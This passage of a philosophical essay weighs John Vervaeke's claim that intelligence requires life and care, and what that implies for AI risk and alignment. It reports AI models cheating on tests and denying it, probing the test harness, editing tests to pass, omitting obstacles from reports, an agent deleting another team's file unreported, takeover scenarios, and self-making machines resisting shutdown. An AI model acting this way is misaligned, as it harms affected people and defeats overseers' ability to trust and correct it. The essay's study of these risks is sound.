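In the early 2024 conversation, Schindler raised the opposite objection. He finds it plausible that intelligence requires life, but doubts that people could build a living thing. Intelligence, he said, is a way of being before it is a way of acting. An organism has a unity that comes before its parts, whereas an engineer starts with parts and assembles them. Living things beget other living things, and begetting is different from making. He joked that he would take an AI seriously when he saw it poop, because that would suggest an organic relationship with its surroundings. His objection is compatible with all three premises, but it challenges Vervaeke's further belief that artificial systems could become self-making.

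Vervaeke agreed that intelligence is a way of being, but he saw no reason in principle why people could not create it. He compared it to flight. Only living things could fly until people worked out aerodynamics and built aeroplanes, and nobody says that a passenger who flies to Dallas has only simulated the trip. The builders also discovered that lift and propulsion can come from separate mechanisms, although a bird's wings provide both. Schindler replied that making something that can fly is different from making a bird.

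The aeroplane analogy supports functionalism at least as much as it supports Vervaeke's argument, because an aeroplane flies without having a metabolism or caring about anything. If intelligence is like flight, a machine that does what intelligent beings do is intelligent, whether or not it is alive. But intelligence may differ from flight by depending on what a system is, in which case Schindler can say that the analogy misses his point.

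Vervaeke could answer that intelligence requires self-making just as flight requires lift, but that it no more requires flesh and blood than flight requires feathers. This position is coherent, but the analogy gives no reason to believe it. Before anyone understood aerodynamics, a birdwatcher might have said that flight required feathers. The example of flight shows only that an artefact can really do something that once only living things could do.

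Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, use the same comparison against LLMs, though not in reply to Vervaeke. They say we should no more take a model's output for human language than expect to learn something important about how hummingbirds fly from an Airbus. That is a fair warning to anyone who wants to learn about people by studying LLMs, but an Airbus can fly without flying as a hummingbird does, so the comparison doesn't show that LLMs can't be intelligent.

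### Intelligence without rationality

Care is also part of Vervaeke's account of rationality, by which he means reflecting on and correcting one's own self-deception out of concern for the truth. The shortcuts that make an agent intelligent can hide facts that would correct its mistakes, and more intelligence may not help. For example, an investor who is attached to a company can use her intelligence to find better excuses for keeping the shares. To notice this, she has to apply her intelligence to her own thinking, and Vervaeke thinks she will do so only if she cares about being right.

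To support the distinction, he said in the 2024 conversation that intelligence accounts for maybe 30% of the variance in rationality, or a correlation of about 0.55. The psychologist Keith Stanovich has reported both weaker and stronger relationships. In 2008 he and Richard West reported that many thinking biases, including the tendency to favour one's own side, were largely unrelated to cognitive ability. But in their 2016 book with Maggie Toplak, *The Rationality Quotient*, the total score on a broad test of rational thinking correlated with cognitive ability at about 0.7, which would put the shared variance at nearly half.

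Vervaeke's 30% is therefore a reasonable middle figure, but the figure depends heavily on the test. Like g, it describes differences between people, so we can learn little about machines from it. Stanovich's tests mostly measure whether people reason well, for example about probability, and a system could pass many of them without caring about the truth.

Vervaeke argues that LLMs are highly intelligent but also highly irrational. He says they confabulate (make things up and present them as fact) and don't care that they do. There is plenty of evidence that LLMs behave badly. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five leading models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. But this doesn't show that the models cheat because they are not alive.

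The differences between models are more informative. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results on how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, such as by tampering with the scoring or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

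Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and averages each one's results over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

None of these models is alive, so being alive can't explain why one cheats almost 80 times as often as another. The difference presumably comes from how developers built and trained them. A system evidently doesn't have to be alive to avoid cheating in more than 99% of runs on tasks like these. Being alive doesn't guarantee honesty either, since some people cheat on exams.

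Vervaeke could reply that avoiding a shortcut is different from caring about the truth. Training might teach a model to avoid familiar kinds of cheating, or to behave well when it can tell that it is being tested, without making it honest in new situations. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) offers some support for this. The study gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With no warning against cheating, 37.1% of the successful attempts involved cheating. Warnings reduced the models' overall tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating under the strictest warning, and four cheated more when warned. The method also shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the system that ran the test, a change that a model that cared about solving the task honestly would have no reason to make.

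Even the model that cheated least in Gray Swan's test had trouble with another kind of honesty. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that on two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) drew a distinction close to Vervaeke's, though not in response to him. He credited Astra with "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom", and complained that it often pursued what an automated grader would reward over what the user wanted.

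OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. The models could evidently report many of these obstacles, but did not do so reliably without a reminder. Vervaeke would say that they lacked care for the truth. That may be a fair description of the failure, but a few added instructions prevented much of it, which counts against the idea that only a living system could do better.

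## What does the argument imply about the risks of AI?

Vervaeke argues that language models care about nothing, and he sees this as a danger. In the early 2024 conversation with Pageau and Schindler, he said that powerful machines might kill people without meaning to, because they are indifferent to everything, including us.

Vervaeke also worries that engineers built these machines without a science of intelligence. He says he told students as early as 2001 that he feared we would "hack" our way into AI. He compares the result to the atomic bomb, whose explosions people stood and watched because they did not understand the radiation. Without a theory of how a system picks out what matters, its builders will struggle to predict what it will overlook.

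An indifferent model can do damage only once people give it a task and the tools to carry it out. In Gray Swan's storage test, the agent deleted another team's file because it had been told to free up space, not out of hostility toward that team. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes an extreme case, "cognitive indifference", in which a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) uses the planet's resources without regard for human existence.

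An AI system pursuing a goal can harm people who are in its way, whether or not the goal is really its own. So Vervaeke can hold that LLMs have no goals of their own and still think they are dangerous. Someone who rejects his argument about care can have the same worry.

### Jaeger's calmer conclusion

Johannes Jaeger, lead author of the 2024 paper that Vervaeke co-wrote, shares most of the theory but worries much less about runaway AI. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) puts the chance that an LLM will ever become a true agent at almost zero. He calls an autonomous general AI that escapes human control "an extremely unlikely scenario" and predicts that general AI, if it ever arrives, will come from a biological laboratory.

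Jaeger concludes that policy should address narrow AI, meaning tools that imitate particular abilities. He calls regulation urgent, worries about deceptive uses of these tools and their effects on human behaviour, and wants designers to make algorithms easy to tell apart from real agents. He quotes Dennett, who compared "counterfeit people" to counterfeit money.

These are sensible policies, but Jaeger too quickly infers that algorithms without true agency aren't dangerous. He reasons that they will continue to rely on people to "mediate their effect on the world". That was a fair description of a chatbot in 2023, but an agent can run commands and delete files without a person approving each step. It can cause harm this way whether or not it has goals in the biological sense.

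### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped invent training from human feedback, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. Two months later, he opened a series of lectures in Toronto by claiming that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue goals and control what happens on Earth, and that even a US president could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military.

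Paul Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover in the coming year at about 10%, as reported in Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, an AI able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. The second figure is higher partly because an AI that could take over might not do so.

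Christiano worries, as Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'*, that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Suppose a model attempts a programming task a thousand times, and in five attempts it edits the test instead of fixing the program. If the grader gives those five attempts full marks, training makes the model more likely to edit tests. A better grader catches this trick, but then the only tricks still rewarded are the ones it can't detect. For a capable enough model, one of them might be to take control of the computers and people that award the score.

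This process doesn't require the model to want or need anything. Christiano was not responding to Vervaeke, and his numbers are personal estimates, but the mechanism explains why a model's lack of care doesn't protect us from it. It is also a problem for any plan to teach machines to care, because a grader sees only behaviour and would score a model that had learned to sound concerned about the truth as highly as one that was concerned.

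### Three thresholds

Vervaeke describes a series of points, which he calls thresholds, at which people must decide whether to give machines a further capacity. He doesn't say when they will be reached.

Vervaeke argues that people must first decide whether to make machines that can correct themselves. If they refuse, he expects the machines' mistakes to grow as the machines become more powerful. Companies would then lose millions when a machine did something unexpected, and he thinks these losses would push them to make machines that can correct themselves. Developers can copy intelligence from ordinary writing because nearly every child who has food, safety and people to talk to becomes intelligent. Rationality and wisdom are much rarer, so he argues that people would have to become wiser themselves to give self-correcting machines good examples.

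The next choice is whether to give machines bodies and make them self-making. Vervaeke thinks this choice must follow because genuine self-correction requires care, and care requires something that maintains itself. Building such machines would require energy, rare metals and transport. In the essay, he and his colleagues worried that the military and the pornography industry would be the main drivers of embodied AI. A machine with real needs could be harmed, so its makers would have to ask what was good for it. Vervaeke also says that robotic bodies would make the alignment problem (getting AI to act in line with human interests) worse by "orders of magnitude".

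The third threshold is a culture of machines. No single design suits every job, because improving one kind of performance can worsen another. A scanner that flags every possible tumour, for example, raises more false alarms than one that flags only clear cases. Vervaeke therefore expects many machines, each suited to its own surroundings. Following the philosopher Hegel, he adds that they would have to recognize one another as fellow judges. A machine that set its own standard and alone judged whether it had met it would have trouble discovering that the standard was wrong. By correcting each other, the machines would develop shared norms, which could change within a machine's lifetime, without biological evolution. People would then be dealing with a society of machines, and correcting one would not correct the rest.

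The steps are less tightly linked than Vervaeke suggests. Developers have already trained models to check their own work without giving them bodies. If this limited self-correction prevents most expensive mistakes, companies will have little reason to build anything that cares, and they could stop at the powerful, useful and indifferent machine he fears.

### Curves and forecasts

Vervaeke talks about thresholds because he distrusts predictions. *SOUL OF A.I. #5*, a podcast episode, describes him as sceptical of both apocalyptic and utopian claims. He objects that the popular graphs follow one variable when AI depends on many, and that people are bad at extending exponential curves. A curve also can't show what people will decide at a threshold.

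In early 2024, about ten months after the essay, Vervaeke said the time since then had given evidence that many predictions were premature. That is a fair criticism of anyone who expected extinction or utopia within a year, but ten months is too short a time to refute a forecast for 2030.

Later measurements are harder to dismiss. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to four measures of ability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to models trained for reasoning.

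The acceleration Epoch AI found is a reason not to infer slow progress from Vervaeke's doubts, but it doesn't resolve those doubts. Epoch AI checked four measures instead of relying on one, but each curve still tracked a single measure over time. The acceleration also came from a new kind of model, which nobody could have predicted from a curve drawn through earlier scores. A forecaster who had extended a straight line through those scores would have been wrong, as Vervaeke would expect, but in the direction of predicting too little progress on three of the four measures.

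Vervaeke takes some comfort from his view that intelligence can't grow without limit, since complex systems meet diminishing returns and sometimes collapse, as civilizations do. But a limit is reassuring only if it is low. Thresholds also can't replace forecasts, because a government deciding what to do about self-making machines would act very differently if it had two years than if it had forty.

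### Mentoring and "silicon sages"

Vervaeke's answer to the alignment problem is to raise machines as we raise children. He argues that fixed rules would fail once a machine could change itself, and that our only method for guiding such a being is to mentor it through example, conversation and culture.

Vervaeke wants the mentors to lead machines to care on their own account about what is true, good and beautiful, rather than hand over human values, which he calls "a weird project" in *John Vervaeke Live Q and A* (2023). In his view, a machine that cared about the truth would realize that its intelligence, however vast, was insignificant beside reality, and would become humble. He calls such machines "silicon sages". In the 2024 conversation he put the idea in religious language, saying that we should align the machines to God and then not worry about how they treat us, though he asked the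 others to take this non-theistically.

Vervaeke sees three possible outcomes. The machines might become enlightened and help people do the same. They might fail to become enlightened, in which case we would learn that humans have something unique and could get better at cultivating it. Or they might become enlightened and leave, as in the film *Her*. He considers this the least likely outcome because the sages of history did not abandon everyone else.

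As the joke suggests, the list leaves out the danger of the second outcome. People would live beside very powerful machines that had failed to become wise, and what they learned about human uniqueness would not protect them.

### From truth to humility, and from humility to compassion

The argument is partly right that caring about the truth leads to humility. Anyone who cares about the truth wants to know how likely she is to be mistaken, and overconfidence is a mistake. But this is humility towards reality, which is different from humility towards people. A chess grandmaster can think the game inexhaustible and still ignore a beginner's advice. Suppose a machine and a group of doctors disagreed about 100 diagnoses, and the machine turned out to be right about 95. If it cared about the truth, it should be about 95% confident that it was right the next time they disagreed over a similar case.

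Vervaeke supports the step from humility to compassion with the examples of Socrates, the Buddha and Jesus, whose concern for others grew with their wisdom. But people call someone a sage partly because he was compassionate, so a brilliant hermit who despised everyone would not be on the list. The three were also humans who grew up among other people and inherited the emotions of a social species. A machine that loved only the truth might see the nearest town as land better used for a bigger telescope.

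The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the general form of this worry in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Vervaeke can reply that this is true of intelligence but not of rationality, which on his account includes care. Bostrom's thesis is compatible with that reply, because by "intelligence" he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and he allowed that full rationality might require more.

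They may therefore disagree less than they appear to. The remaining question is whether caring about truth leads to caring about people. If Vervaeke defines rationality to include compassion, a rational machine will be kind, but a machine could then be superb at correcting its own errors without being rational in that sense. He told Pageau that anyone who imagines machines far surpassing us at solving problems should also concede that they could surpass us in care and humility. The orthogonality thesis allows for that possibility but gives no reason to expect it.

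Some AI researchers have related hopes, though they are not responding to Vervaeke. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), the safety researcher David Dalrymple has moved from a research programme based on mathematical verification towards hoping that aligned AIs can recognize shared notions of good. He also thinks they will have to resist being corrupted by training that rewards them for gaming the checks on their work, a concern close to Christiano's. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, in *Imagining and building wise machines*, treat intellectual humility as one of several strategies for managing one's own thinking. If humility is a strategy, developers could try to build and test it in a machine that is not alive.

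### A machine with something to lose

Self-making would give a machine a reason to care, but the machine would care about itself first. The 2024 paper describes staying alive as an organism's first goal. Jaeger points out that people can store, erase and reload an algorithm repeatedly without affecting its performance, whereas a self-making machine would cease to exist if its upkeep stopped for good. It would therefore have its own reason to stop anyone from switching it off. It would also need energy and materials that people need.

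Software without a body might also resist being shut down. Bostrom argued that most goals give a system a reason to keep running, because it can't achieve them if it stops. But that motive depends on the goal, and designers can at least try to set tasks that end. In a self-making machine, by contrast, the drive to survive would underlie everything else it cared about.

Vervaeke knows the risk and compares the machines to his students, many of whom surpass him and come back to share what they have learned. Children also have a stake in their own survival, and most do not turn on their parents. But a child is weaker than the adults around her for years, which gives them time to notice if something is going wrong, and evolution has given children and parents reasons to be attached to each other. The mentors of a very powerful machine might not get a second attempt, and Vervaeke admits that there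 are no guarantees even with children.

The proposal would therefore add a danger that present systems don't pose, in the hope of ending their indifference. That could be reasonable if there were no safer way to end it.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose almost the opposite. Their "Scientist AI" would have no goals and take no actions in the world. One part would generate theories that explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. It could also check an AI agent's proposed actions. Suppose it gives a 70% chance to a theory on which an action has a 1% risk of serious harm, and a 30% chance to a theory on which the risk is 20%. The overall risk is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 20%, or 6.7%, so the system would block the action if the limit were 5%.

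This machine would keep track of its own uncertainty, which is a kind of humility, but it would have no life to protect. People would still have to tell it which questions mattered. Vervaeke could object to this, but it is an advantage for safety. A more serious weakness is that someone could turn the machine into the planning half of an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answers. Critics also doubt that it would be as sound in practice as on paper, and warn that it could arrive too late because the leading companies are moving fast and spending heavily.

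### The people who would do the mentoring

Both plans depend on developers choosing caution over speed, and Pageau doubted that they would. He said that companies build AI because they are afraid of coming last, and that warnings don't deter them, citing Elon Musk, who called AI extremely dangerous and then started building his own. Vervaeke agreed that companies face this pressure but said that people inside them were listening to him. He put the chance of success below 70% but well above zero, and repeated that expensive failures would give companies a reason to want wiser machines. Companies would have a reason to fix failures that cost them money, but preventing failures that harm other people usually requires laws.

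Pageau also feared idolatry. He said that people tend to worship what they make, and that those who put AI above themselves would be handing power to its owners. His daughter had received a survey from the Quebec government asking whether students would confide in AI counsellors. Vervaeke said that cults were already forming around AI, and that he chose the word "sages" to make clear that nobody should be building gods. But people might worship even a humble machine, since they have founded religions around sages too.

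Pageau illustrated his third worry with the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who brings brooms to life without the wisdom to control them. He thought language carries ancient patterns, such as the urge to find a scapegoat, which could pass through the machines into society before anyone recognized them. Vervaeke thought this strengthened his own complaint that engineers had hacked their way into AI. But he answered that language also carries the teachings of the Buddha, Plato and Jesus, who opposed the logic of sacrifice, and that people could put more of these teachings into the training data.

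Schindler was more worried that people would align themselves with the machines. Discussions of alignment usually assume that people will stay the same, he said, but we already reinterpret the mind to fit the drugs we have for treating it. If a heartless intelligence designs our homes, bus routes and menus and writes our music, we may develop heartless habits. Vervaeke agreed that this could happen but denied that it was inevitable. He reluctantly predicted that some people would give in and become "cyborgs" while others would hold on to the bodily and spiritual parts of life that machines don't share. Schindler's worry doesn't depend on a takeover or on whether machines can ever be intelligent, and it is close to Jaeger's concern about how narrow AI affects human behaviour.
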